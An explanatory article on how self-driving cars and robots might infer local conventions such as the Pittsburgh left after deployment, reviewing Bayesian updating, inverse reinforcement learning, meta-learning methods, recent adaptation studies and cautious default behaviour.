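# How robots and vehicles learn local norms from the people around them after deployment

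## What a newly arrived agent has to learn, and from what evidence

Robots and self-driving vehicles work among people whose habits differ from place to place. Such a machine is an *agent*, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may arrive in a new town with the traffic code and a good map but without knowing, as residents do, how people there behave and what they expect of one another. It has to learn most of this by watching people who are going about their own business and are not trying to teach it. Such arrivals are no longer rare. Riders can hail Waymo's driverless taxis in about 15 cities, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026), and the company plans to enter 20 more markets over the coming years.

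A self-driving car is waiting at a red light in a town where it has never driven. Across the intersection, another car is signaling left, and the traffic light has no left-turn arrow. The Pennsylvania transportation department's *Online Driver's Manual* requires drivers turning left to yield to oncoming vehicles going straight. In some towns, though, when the light turns green, the first driver going straight waits a moment to let the first left-turner go. Pittsburgh is so well known for this habit that it is called the "Pittsburgh left". The newly arrived car has not yet learned whether drivers in this town do the same, and it could face the problem when going straight or when turning left.

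A *local convention* is a regular way of behaving that people in a place follow and expect others to follow. The left turn depends on this expectation, since the driver who turns first is counting on the other to wait. A *norm* is a shared standard of behavior whose breach others disapprove of or punish. In Pittsburgh the turn is plainly a convention, but it is less clearly a norm, because people there disagree about it. Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?* recalls that Bill Peduto, as mayor, praised the practice as an expression of local kindness, while Le'Veon Bell, a running back for the city's football team, called local drivers "wicked" for it in 2016 after one of them cut him off. These two opinions illustrate the disagreement, though they don't show how widespread it is. An agent that only counted left turns would learn the convention but would not learn that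 people disagree about it.

Tan and Ong (2019) draw a similar distinction in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, a paper on how people infer norms. They treat a norm as a constraint shared by people in the same setting, separate from what each person wants. They set aside statistical regularities because an observer can learn those directly. For the car at the light, the evidence of a norm lies mostly in people's reactions. A horn directed at a driver who refuses to let the left-turner through suggests that drivers there are expected to yield, while a horn directed at the left-turner suggests that they are not.

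A *risky convention* is a local convention that raises the chance of injury or damage, whether or not it is legal. The Pittsburgh left is an example. According to TribLive's *Pittsburgh left seen by many as a local right*, the oncoming driver may wait patiently, brake hard, or hit the turning car. Much of the danger comes from mismatched expectations. Two locals who both expect the turn will usually manage it, but a local and a newcomer, such as a newly arrived agent, may not.

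Legality is a separate question from risk, and the law leaves much open. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), gives the example of changing lanes in congested traffic. The law forbids a collision but does not describe how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. Many conventions cover situations like this and break no rule. The Pittsburgh left, in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green, is a harder case because it does break a rule.

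### Accommodating and imitating

If the car works out that the town does have the convention, it could use that knowledge in two ways. *Accommodating* a convention means allowing for others who follow it. When the car is going straight, it is ready for an oncoming driver to turn left across its path, and it holds back until that driver's intention is clear. *Imitating* a convention means following it oneself. When the car is turning left, it goes first and relies on the oncoming driver to wait.

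Wrongly accommodating a convention is much less dangerous than wrongly imitating one. A car that waits at a green light to accommodate a convention the town does not have loses a second or two and perhaps irritates the driver behind, with some small risk of a rear-end collision. If the car imitates that convention instead, it turns into the path of a vehicle with the right of way, whose driver has no reason to brake. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify accommodating, but imitating needs much stronger evidence, if anything could justify it at all. A car can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a convention that does exist, in which case a car going straight sets off on green into another driver's turn.

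Uber seems to have separated knowing a local norm from following it as early as 2016. About a month after the company put self-driving taxis on Pittsburgh's streets that year, an unnamed employee described Pittsburgh lefts as something "the cars know about but do not perform themselves" (Digital Trends, *Uber’s Pittburgh robotaxis amuse riders, still struggle with double parked cars*). One anonymous remark is weak evidence of how the software worked, but it fits with the article's report that Uber programmed the cars to obey all traffic laws, which would have ruled out the turn anyway.

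A robot car may need to do more than accommodate local driving habits. Bryan Salesky, then chief executive of the self-driving company Argo AI, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Every city's drivers have quirks* (2021) that a robot car has to be aware of habits like the Pittsburgh left to fit in with other traffic, and that cars without reasonably natural driving skills would make people mad. Wang and colleagues explain more generally that a vehicle both receives social cues from other drivers and sends them, so an autonomous car that waits a strict three seconds at a stop sign leaves everyone else wondering why it is not moving. They add that they are not claiming autonomous vehicles should violate traffic regulations.

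This argument is strongest when the convention is harmless. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) gives two examples of habits its software learned from other drivers: where to wait in a particular intersection before turning, and driving slightly slower up San Francisco's steep hills, as residents often do. Copying these habits has almost no downside and makes the car easier for other people to predict. Copying the left turn has the same benefit but could cause a collision.

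A Pittsburgh left made at the oncoming driver's invitation does not fit neatly into either category. Pittsburgh Magazine distinguishes turns that the oncoming driver invites, with a wave or a blink of the headlights, from turns made uninvited. A car that turns first after a wave is, strictly speaking, imitating, but it is acting on evidence about that particular driver as well as a belief about the town. In TribLive's *Carnegie Mellon researchers teach autonomous vehicles to navigate narrow car lined streets*, Killing, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, counts the Pittsburgh left among the situations that a car may have to negotiate with other vehicles, where hard-and-fast rules are not enough. A car that knows the convention can predict what is likely, but it cannot be sure what the driver opposite is about to do.

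### Learning from people who are not teaching

Much of robot learning relies on *demonstrators*, people who perform a task so that the machine can learn it. A demonstrator picks clear examples, repeats them, and corrects the result. A *bystander* is someone whose ordinary behavior the agent observes, but who isn't demonstrating anything to it. Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reported in January 2026 that Waymo staff had spent two months driving the cars by hand to familiarize the technology with the city. The staff at the wheel were close to being demonstrators, and everyone else on the street was a bystander.

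Bystanders are worse evidence than demonstrators, partly because they have goals of their own. A driver who lets a left-turner through may be following a convention, but may also be in no hurry, or may want the turning car out of the way because it is blocking a friend. Bystanders also make mistakes, and they won't tell the agent which actions to ignore, as a demonstrator could. A driver looking at a phone when the light changes leaves the same gap as a courteous driver, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

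People may also react to things the agent does not detect. An oncoming driver may have stopped for a child at the curb whom a van hides from the car's sensors. The agent may also be bad at reading some signals. Eastern Eye notes that British zebra crossings typically depend on subtle eye contact between driver and pedestrian, and an agent that misses the glance records only that some cars stop and others do not. The agent's presence also affects the behavior it observes, because road users continually respond to one another, and people may treat an odd-looking car with a spinning sensor on the roof differently from the way they treat their neighbors.

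The last difficulty is that the agent may be expected to follow different rules from the people around it. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people online about how an autonomous golf cart should behave among pedestrians in places like shopping malls and airport terminals. In one scenario, the cart travels along a corridor with everyone walking in the same direction. Participants who imagined themselves as pedestrians significantly preferred the cart on the left over the right or the middle, most often citing the traffic rule that faster vehicles keep left. Those who imagined themselves as passengers had no significant preference between left and right. Golchoubian and colleagues also mention a robot wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers in 2018, that learned to keep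 right by observing pedestrians. That was presumably correct for a wheelchair, but a cart that learned the same thing would travel on the side pedestrians liked less. The survey used sketches and participants from the United States and Canada, so it measures stated preferences rather than what people do when a cart comes up behind them. Still, before copying bystanders, any agent has to determine whether people would put it in the same category as them.

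### States, rewards and odds

A few terms from machine learning and probability make it possible to state the problem exactly. All the numbers below are invented.

A *state* describes whatever matters for the choice at hand at one moment. At the intersection, it would include the color of the light, the positions and speeds of both cars, and the blinking signal. Whether the town has the convention is also part of the situation, but it is hidden because no sensor can detect it directly.

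An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as going or waiting. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete pass through the intersection, including the approach.

A *reward function* gives each state and action a number that measures how good it is. Suppose a driver going straight loses 1 point for every second of delay and 1,000 points for a crash. The driver loses 2 points by waiting two seconds and, on average, 1,000 points times the probability of a crash by going. Going is therefore better when that probability is below 1 in 500.

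*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses this reasoning and infers the reward function that best explains observed behavior. If the driver waits, he may put the risk of a crash above 1 in 500, or the assumed reward function may have left out something he gains by letting other people go first. Several reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and a single trajectory is seldom enough to tell which is right.

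*Bayes' rule* describes how an observation should change a probability. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and the *posterior* is its probability afterward. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose one town in ten has the left-turn convention, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. In towns with the convention, the first oncoming driver lets the left-turner go in 60% of encounters. Elsewhere this happens in 10%, out of courtesy or inattention. Seeing it once therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6, which changes the odds to 6 to 9, a posterior probability of 40%. A second sighting makes the odds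 36 to 9, or 80%. If a third driver then goes straight without waiting, the ratio is 40/90, and the posterior falls to 64%. Multiplying the ratios assumes the observations are independent once the type of town is fixed, which fails if, for example, the same driver comes around twice.

*Meta-learning* trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Here each task might be one town. A system trained on many towns can learn which habits tend to vary, how common each variant is, and which details of a scene indicate the local variant. *Few-shot IRL* applies this idea to reward functions, using knowledge from related tasks to infer a new one from a handful of observed trajectories.

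### Why not learn everything beforehand

Conventions vary from city to city. In Palo Alto, according to the Los Angeles Times, putting a toe into the road will often stop an oncoming car, while in Pittsburgh or Chicago pedestrians should not expect a car to stop just because they enter a crosswalk. A single setting for "American pedestrians" would therefore be wrong in some places. Developers can't simply look these conventions up. The official manual contains the rule that the Pittsburgh left breaks, and local people have had little reason to write down the exception as precisely as software needs.

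Conventions can also change, although this may take a long time. Residents told TribLive in 2006 that the left-turn habit was too ingrained to disappear, and the Los Angeles Times still called it widespread fifteen years later. A single intersection can change overnight if the city installs a left-turn arrow, because the practice occurs at signals without one.

The main objection is that companies can deal with all this themselves before they start service. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how, in each new city, the company compares its driving with a proven baseline, identifies unusual local characteristics, refines the software where necessary and distributes the changes in regular releases. Waymo says, without giving a count, that these local nuances are "becoming fewer with every city". The British company Wayve (2025) is more ambitious and expects one model to work across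 continents and driving cultures. If these companies are right, there will be less to learn on arrival.

A newly arrived vehicle will probably always have something to learn locally, and testing in each new city is slow. In Pittsburgh, Waymo now drives autonomously with a safety driver and does not yet have state permission to operate without one. An executive told WPXI (*Waymo's autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh*, 2026) that the company tests for many hundreds of thousands of miles before it accepts even trusted outside riders. PhillyVoice reports that testing lasted 14 to 15 months in Atlanta and Dallas. That is practical for a taxi company that plans to stay in a large city for years, but not for a privately owned car that passes through six towns in an afternoon or a delivery robot that moves to a different hospital. Central updates and learning on the spot can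 also work together, with vehicles detecting differences and engineers deciding how to respond.

### The order of the task

Before the agent arrives, its developers use data from many places to teach it what tends to vary, so it reaches the intersection with a prior probability that left-turners go first there. On arrival it follows a *safe default*, the behavior it keeps to until it learns the local norms. At the light, a reasonable default is to yield when turning left and, when going straight, to check that the oncoming car is staying put before moving off.

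A newly arrived vehicle can copy the cars around it without modeling why they act as they do, or it can treat each encounter as evidence and update the probability that a local convention exists. The number of encounters it needs for the second approach depends on its prior, how consistently local people follow the convention, and how often the same behavior occurs by chance in places without the convention.

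The agent, or the people responsible for it, needs an *adoption threshold*, the posterior probability of a convention above which the agent acts on it. The threshold for yielding to left-turners should be far lower than the threshold for turning first, because wrongly turning first is more dangerous, and the developers may decide that no probability is high enough to justify turning first. Any threshold short of certainty will sometimes produce a *false adoption*, in which the agent acts on a convention that does not exist locally. Someone therefore has to test what the agent has learned, preferably before it matters, and be able to return the agent to the safe default if it has learned the wrong convention.

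## What to learn before deployment so that a few observations suffice

A car that has observed three or four drivers at a green light has very little evidence of how people in that town drive. It has to infer the local norms mostly from what it learned elsewhere, and its developers have to decide in advance which parts of its software those few observations can change.

### Why a few trajectories are ambiguous

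Many IRL methods assume that people usually, though not always, choose the trajectory with the higher total reward. The *maximum-entropy* model makes this precise:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one. If a driver at the light can only wait or go, the odds that he waits are *e* raised to the reward for waiting minus the reward for going.

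In an invented example, two drivers going straight each lose 2 points by waiting two seconds for a left-turner. One gains 3 points from being courteous and sees no danger in going. The other cares nothing for courtesy but puts the risk of a crash at 3 in 1,000. A crash would lose him 1,000 points, so he expects to lose 3 points on average by going. Waiting is 1 point better than going for both drivers, so the model gives both a 73% chance of waiting, and even a year of watching them at this intersection would not tell them apart. At a wider intersection with plenty of room to brake, the worried driver would usually go and the courteous one would usually still wait, so a car that had picked the wrong explanation would make the wrong prediction there.

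Neural networks make the problem worse, because a flexible reward function can explain five trajectories in many ways. Researchers used to get around this by hand-picking a few relevant features, which amounts to a strong prior. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the prior from related tasks instead.

The example of the two drivers shows why that helps. Suppose data from many towns show that the weight drivers give to courtesy has a standard deviation of 2 points, while the weight they give to avoiding the danger has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the two weights vary independently and follow normal distributions, an observation that depends only on their sum should change the estimate of courtesy 16 times as much as the estimate of danger, because the variances are 4 and 0.25. When a driver waits,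 the car then has good reason to favor courtesy as the explanation, although the driver may still be waiting because of the danger.

### A reward function that adapts in a few steps

The method that Xu and colleagues developed, MandRIL, looks for a set of starting parameters, θ, from which a reward function can adapt quickly. Each training task comes with several demonstrations, which the method divides into two groups. It computes the IRL loss on one group, a number that is high when the current reward function makes the demonstrated trajectories improbable, and takes a small step that reduces it:

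φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

The step size is α, and φ is the set of reward parameters adapted to that task. The method then measures how well φ explains the demonstrations it held back, and adjusts θ to reduce the total loss across all the tasks:

minimize over θ: Σ L_test(φ)

Training therefore favors a θ that is a good place to start from, even if it fits no single task well.

Each step lowers the reward of states that an agent following the current reward would visit more often than the demonstrator did, and raises the reward of states it would visit less often. For example, if the agent would set off as soon as the light turns green but the observed drivers wait two seconds, the step raises the reward for waiting.

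Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or carry it to another place. Given five demonstrations in a house absent from training, MandRIL succeeded in 82.6% of tasks, compared with 76.5% for learning the reward from scratch. Before adapting, MandRIL succeeded in only 25.3%. Nearly all of its advantage over learning from scratch came from the carrying tasks, where it succeeded 56.3% of the time compared with 48.1%. Both methods succeeded in about 90% of the simple navigation tasks. Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the training tasks, did worse than starting from scratch.

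This advantage can be short-lived. In a simpler game world, learning from scratch caught up once it had 20 or more demonstrations. If a signal has a 90-second cycle and a left-turner is first in line every other cycle, 20 encounters take an hour. These invented figures suggest that a good starting point matters much more to a car that is passing through than to a taxi fleet that stays for years.

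MandRIL also gives the car a single adapted reward function without a probability. Taking only a few gradient steps keeps the adapted parameters φ near the initial parameters θ, which works like a prior, but Xu and colleagues say this only coarsely approximates a proper Bayesian prior for deep networks. A car that has to compare the probability of a convention with an adoption threshold would need another way to estimate that probability.

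### A hidden variable inferred from one trajectory

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, kept the reward function fixed after training and gave it an extra input. Their method, PEMIRL, has two main parts:

- An inference network, q(m | τ), reads a trajectory τ and estimates a hidden variable m, which stands for the kind of task.
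- A reward function, f(s, a, m), scores an action a in a state s, given that kind of task.

In a new task, one demonstration is enough to estimate m, and that estimate immediately selects a reward function. For the car, m might come to represent whether drivers in a town let left-turning cars go first.

PEMIRL learns from demonstrations that nobody has sorted by task, which would suit a developer with recordings from many towns and no list of their conventions. Training could produce a reward function that does not vary with m and instead reflects an average of all the demonstrations. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favors a strong statistical link between m and the trajectories the reward function produces, so that the inference network can recover m from them.

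Their experiments also give the best reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behavior. In a simulated maze, the agent saw a demonstration of a route around a barrier to a new goal, and the researchers then moved the barrier to the other side. Agents that copied the demonstrated behavior scored about −29 (scores nearer zero are better). An agent trained afresh on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9.0, not far from the expert's −5.4. When the barrier stayed in place, PEMIRL scored −7.4, slightly worse than a method that copied behavior (−6.7). For the car, then, inferring a reward would be most useful when the car watches drivers at one intersection and has to deal with another of a different shape. But training afresh on the reward took trial and error, which a car could do only in simulation.

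Yu and colleagues' tests also differ from a real street because the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, whereas human drivers are sometimes distracted. An estimate of m from one ordinary driver would mix the town's habits with that driver's mood, and separating them takes several drivers.

### Updating only the last layer

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, left rewards out altogether. Their system predicts how other road users will move. The early layers of its neural network turn a scene into features, and the last layer combines those features into a prediction:

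y = Φ(x) w + ε

Here, x is the recent history of the scene, Φ(x) the features, w the weights of the last layer, y the road user's next movement, and ε noise. After deployment, only w changes. A *Kalman filter*, a standard way of tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, keeps a best estimate w̄ of the weights and a covariance S that measures its uncertainty.

The filter alternates between two steps. Before an observation, the prediction step allows for the possibility that the weights have drifted:

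w̄⁻ = A w̄ + b

S⁻ = A S Aᵀ + Σ_ν

A and b describe the expected drift, and Σ_ν is the variance of the unexpected drift. (The simplest choice is to set A to the identity matrix and b to zero, so that the best estimate stays where it was.) After the observation, the correction step compares the prediction with what happened:

e = y − Φ w̄⁻

P = Φ S⁻ Φᵀ + Σ_ε

K = S⁻ Φᵀ P⁻¹

w̄ = w̄⁻ + K e

S = S⁻ − K Φ S⁻

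The prediction error is e, and P is the variance the filter predicted for it, given the noise variance Σ_ε. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves.

In a one-number example, also invented, w is the time that the first oncoming driver typically waits after the light turns green, and Φ is 1. The car's initial estimate is 1 second, with S = 0.9, Σ_ν = 0.1 and Σ_ε = 3. The prediction step leaves the estimate at 1 second and raises its variance to 1. The car then observes a driver waiting 3 seconds, so e = 2, P = 4 and K = 0.25. The estimate rises to 1.5 seconds and its variance falls to 0.75. A second 3-second wait raises the estimate to about 1.8 seconds. The drift variance Σ_ν keeps the estimate's variance from ever reaching zero, so old evidence slowly loses its influence.

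During meta-learning, which happens before deployment, the system runs the filter over recorded trajectories and adjusts the features and starting estimates so that its predictions are accurate after the filter's updates. The network also learns how noisy each kind of situation is, so that a pause in a chaotic scene changes the weights less than a pause in an orderly one.

Ivanovic and colleagues trained their system on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, and tested it on recordings from Palo Alto. When they gave it local data in advance, it predicted better than a conventionally fine-tuned network after only 200 updates. Some of the improvement, perhaps much of it, came from adapting to differences in how the data were recorded and labeled rather than to how people drive in Palo Alto. The nuScenes data have two frames per second and the Palo Alto data have ten,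 and the maps label lanes differently. In one example, half a second of observation corrected predictions that had overshot because of the different frame rate.

The system can also adapt while running, but it does so separately for each road user. After observing one car for a second, it predicts that car better, but this doesn't improve its predictions for the next car. To adapt to the town, it needs a small set of local recordings from several road users, which engineers supply before deployment. A car with this system could accommodate the left-turn convention by predicting that the oncoming driver will turn, but the adaptation wouldn't make the car turn first itself. This limit is useful when a convention is risky. An inferred reward function has no such limit, because a car could use it either to predict other drivers or to decide how to drive.

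### One driving model, recalibrated for another country

The most direct test of adapting a vehicle to local habits comes from Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define driving culture as an informal pattern of behavior that drivers in a community share, beyond following the traffic rules. Their model separates what drivers everywhere have in common from what varies between countries:

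Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a)ᵀ w

Q is the value of taking action a in state s. Ψ is a neural network that produces 12 numbers summarizing the action's likely consequences, with later moments counting for less. The vector w holds 12 weights that represent the local culture. Lu and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and trained Ψ on recordings from German highways. They then froze Ψ and fitted the weights to 1.33% of a Chinese highway dataset or 2.2% of an American one.

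Their clearest results concern *time to collision*, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. They compared the distribution of these times in the model's driving with the distribution among local drivers. The baseline they trained only on local data was an LSTM, a common type of neural network for sequences. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

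| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, recalibrated | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| LSTM trained locally | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| LSTM trained locally | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Lane changes followed a similar pattern. The recalibrated model changed lanes about as often as local drivers did, in 32% of trajectories for China and 29% for the US. The LSTM came close when it had all the local data, but with 5% of the data its rates rose to 53% and 56%.

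The comparison with the unchanged German model is the more informative one, since the two versions differ only in the recalibration. Refitting twelve weights clearly helped, though not on every measure. When Lu and colleagues compared driving styles in the US, recalibration cut the error in speed from 2.3 to 0.09 m/s but slightly increased the error in acceleration, from 0.40 to 0.46 m/s².

The comparison with the LSTM is much weaker evidence. The recalibrated model has a different design and was also trained on the whole German dataset, so its advantage could come from either or both. Separating these effects would take at least two more tests: the same model trained only on the small local sample, and an LSTM trained on the German data and then fine-tuned locally. Until someone runs them, the headline claim that the method needs 98.67% less local data is hard to assess.

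It is also unclear how much the learned weights reflect culture. Speeds in the German recordings were mostly between 15 and 45 m/s, while the recalibrated models for China and the US drove at 0 to 25 m/s. Drivers in a traffic jam leave different gaps from drivers on an open road, whatever country they are in. Some of the reported figures also look doubtful. In the two sample cases, one Chinese and one American, the errors in forward acceleration are identical to four decimal places for both models, which suggests a copying mistake.

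Even if all the results hold, engineers still have to collect the local data and refit the weights offline, so the car doesn't learn on arrival. If the percentages apply to the mileage Lu and colleagues report, the local samples come to roughly 87 km of driving in China and 111 km in the US, far more than a handful of encounters. The method also needs some local data, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fall short in places that have none.

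The weights change the vehicle's own acceleration, so the recalibrated car imitates local drivers in everything the model covers. The method does not distinguish harmless habits from risky ones, and in the tests a closer match to local times to collision counts as an improvement even if local drivers leave too little room.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has cast doubt on whether meta-learned rewards are an efficient way to learn one new task. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, split the reward into two parts. One is a network that looks at a demonstration and judges whether an action is what an expert at that task would do, using patterns it has learned across many tasks. The other estimates how many steps the agent is from a state that an expert would visit, and gives the agent credit for getting closer:

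reward = d(s, a) + λ [p(s) − p(s′)]

Here d is the expert judgment, p is the distance from expert behavior, s′ is the next state, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a reward learned from them gives little help to an agent that has already gone wrong. The second part addresses this old problem.

Across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.0% for PEMIRL. The gap overstates PEMIRL's weakness, because all the methods had the same amount of training and PEMIRL uses much of it to prepare for tasks that were not in this test. The best of the older methods succeeded 40.7% of the time, which is more troubling for IRL because that method inferred no reward and only copied demonstrations after training on related tasks. Liu and Zhang suggest that with few demonstrations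 and a lot of variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly.

Their own method needs practice in the target environment, including making mistakes and learning to recover from them. A robot arm can safely miss a drawer handle a few hundred times, but a car can't practice left turns that way in traffic. It would need a simulator whose other drivers already followed the local convention, which is what the car has yet to learn.

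*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city without local driving data. Its method, NOMAD, builds a simulator from the new city's map, speed limits and traffic density, and fills it with copies of the policy. The copies learn by interacting, with a reward for reaching their destinations and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. Another penalty keeps them close to the human driving that the policy learned in its original city. A policy trained in Boston reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios before this training and in over 90% afterward. It also drove more like human drivers there.

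This is impressive, given that people in Singapore drive on the other side of the road. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues designed NOMAD on the hypothesis that much of the difference between cities lies in their maps, and the results support that. But maps don't show conventions like the Pittsburgh left. Two towns with identical streets, speed limits and traffic would get essentially the same policy from NOMAD, even if drivers let left-turners go first in only one of them. Developers could use NOMAD to adapt a car to the road layout before it arrives, then use the few local observations to teach it conventions.

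Language models are another source of prior knowledge, since people have written a good deal about how to behave in different places. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues describe LLaDA, a system that uses a language model to read local traffic codes and correct driving plans that would break them. They consider it effective for explicit rules but weak on aspects of driving that no code covers. For the left turn, a car that relied on the code would wrongly expect the oncoming driver to wait.

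A language model could instead read newspapers and local forums, where people do discuss such habits, and estimate how likely a town is to have the convention. With the invented numbers used earlier, seeing a single driver let a left-turner through raises the probability from 10% to 40%. If local articles had already raised the prior to 50%, the same sighting would raise it to 86%. However, the model might confuse two towns or repeat a joke about bad drivers as fact. Articles are also far more likely to cover a famous habit in a big city than an ordinary one in a small town. The estimate is a reasonable prior if a few contrary observations can overturn it, but it isn't enough on its own to justify turning across traffic.

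### How companies prepare for a new city

Robotaxi companies seem to do most of this learning centrally. Ivanovic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that companies expand by collecting and labeling large amounts of data in each new place. Four years later, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues describe much the same process, in which a company gathers data on human driving in the target city and fine-tunes its software on it. Waymo prepares for new cities with test drives and regular software releases, which fits this description.

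In these accounts, the learning takes place between drives. A car on the road may respond to the particular driver in front of it, as Ivanovic and colleagues' system does, without updating its model of how people in the town drive. Under the process Waymo describes, if one of its cars met the left-turn habit for the first time this morning, other cars would get the lesson through a later software release. Researchers working on similar problems also tend to leave learning on the road for later. *COTTA* (2026) adapted an American traffic-prediction model for use in South Korea, and got its best results by freezing the part of the network that interprets the scene and retraining the rest on local data. It lists continuous adaptation while driving as future work.

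Wayve hopes to use one model everywhere. According to Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, the company has shown that a large model can drive in new cities without local training if those cities are similar enough to the ones it was trained on. Cities with distinctly different traffic patterns still require local data.

### A town unlike any in training

That condition applies to every method described so far. Xu et al. and Yu et al. both assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. For the car, this amounts to assuming that the new town is drawn from the same collection as the training towns.

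A town can break the assumption mildly or severely. Suppose developers trained the car on 200 towns without the left-turn convention and gave the convention a prior of 1 in 200. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 6, three sightings in a row would still raise its probability to 52%, so a rare convention is manageable. The failure is serious when the model cannot represent the convention at all, because prior odds of zero stay at zero after any number of sightings. For example, Lu and colleagues' 12 weights can change the importance of things the German model already measures. But that model learned on highways, where nobody turns left across oncoming traffic, and no setting of the weights would add those turns.

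Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested something close to this failure. They tried a driving planner with four versions, each trained for a different site, on three unfamiliar maps in Japan. They first tested whether it was enough to choose the most suitable version for each scene, much as PEMIRL's hidden variable selects among the kinds of task seen in training. None of the eight selection methods they tried beat always using the version from the nearest site. Even a perfect choice in every scene would have reduced the average error by only 0.9 meters, from 13.7. One selector distinguished the four training sites perfectly but assigned most of the unfamiliar scenes to a site whose version handled them badly.

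Most of the error came from an open park, which lacked the paired opposing lanes found at every training site. Updating the planner itself worked better than the nearest-site rule. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20 scenes from one of the new areas, mixed with older scenes, the average error across all three new areas fell to 6.9 meters, compared with 12.4 meters for the rule on the same scenes.

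Those 20 scenes are limited evidence. The error measures how far a planned path strays sideways from the direction of the starting lane, so a car that barely moves scores well, and two other adaptation methods achieved low errors by barely moving. The training signal came from maps and routes instead of recorded driving, so the planner learned about the shape of the roads and nothing about the people on them. The gains are also *open-loop*, meaning that Li and colleagues scored the plans without letting the car carry them out. In a separate test across cities, fine-tuning improved the open-loop score but made driving worse when a simulated car followed its own plans.

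Adapting during use, without a separate round of training, has recovered only part of the lost performance. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a model trained only in Boston in three districts of Singapore. In the worst of them, Holland Village, adaptation reduced the error in the planned path from 1.32 meters to 1.25, compared with 0.61 in Boston. The collision rate there fell from 0.51% to 0.47%, compared with 0.01% in Boston. In One-North, it fell from 0.45% to 0.25%. These tests, too, combine unfamiliar roads with unfamiliar behavior, so they don't isolate a local convention. A better test would be to train a model on many towns, leaving out every town with a particular convention, and then check whether the model could learn that convention from a few encounters.

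Until a method passes such a test, a car needs some way to detect that a town is unfamiliar. It can use the expected variance of the prediction error, which the Kalman filter already calculates. In the example above, that variance was 4, a standard deviation of 2 seconds, so a driver who waited 3 seconds instead of the predicted 1 was not unusual. A run of drivers who each waited 11 seconds would be five standard deviations out, a sign that the model was missing something. Li and colleagues found a hint that such warnings can work but can also be too sensitive. One of their selection methods could decline to choose when it was too uncertain. At its stricter setting, it declined in every scene on all three maps, including two where the nearest-site version had done tolerably well, so a car using it would have stayed on its safe default the whole time.

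## How to behave while local norms are still unknown

A car new to a town has to choose how to act at its first green light, before it has observed any local drivers. Its safe default could be to follow the traffic code, or to act in a way that is acceptable under any convention the town might have. It could also use a fixed safety check to rule out dangerous maneuvers, or slow down and, where possible, ask someone. Developers will probably need to combine these approaches, because each fails in different situations.

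### Following the written law

The traffic code is the simplest default because the car already has it. A car that always follows the code also can't break the law by imitating a convention that doesn't exist locally. When turning left, for example, it yields to oncoming traffic, which is safe in every town. If local drivers customarily let left-turning cars go first, an oncoming driver may wait for the car to turn, and both lose a few seconds.

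The code helps much less when the car is going straight, because it contains no warning about the Pittsburgh left. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an Intel paper (Weast, 2020), gives a similar example in which a driver runs a red light. A self-driving car with a green light has the right to proceed, and the driver would be at fault if it hit him, but the car could have avoided the crash.

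### Acting acceptably under every plausible convention

A more cautious car would prepare for every convention the town might have until the evidence rules it out. Whether going straight or turning left at the light, it would let the oncoming car go first. Yielding protects it from a convention it has not yet identified, which following the traffic code would not do.

The approach fails when plausible conventions require opposite actions. If people in a hospital might pass each other on the left or on the right, a delivery robot meeting someone in a corridor can only stop, because neither side is acceptable under both conventions. Preparing for everything also makes a vehicle very cautious. Weast points out that a car required never to hit the vehicle ahead would have to assume that every vehicle can brake as hard as a race car. It would leave enormous gaps, slow the traffic and annoy other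 drivers.

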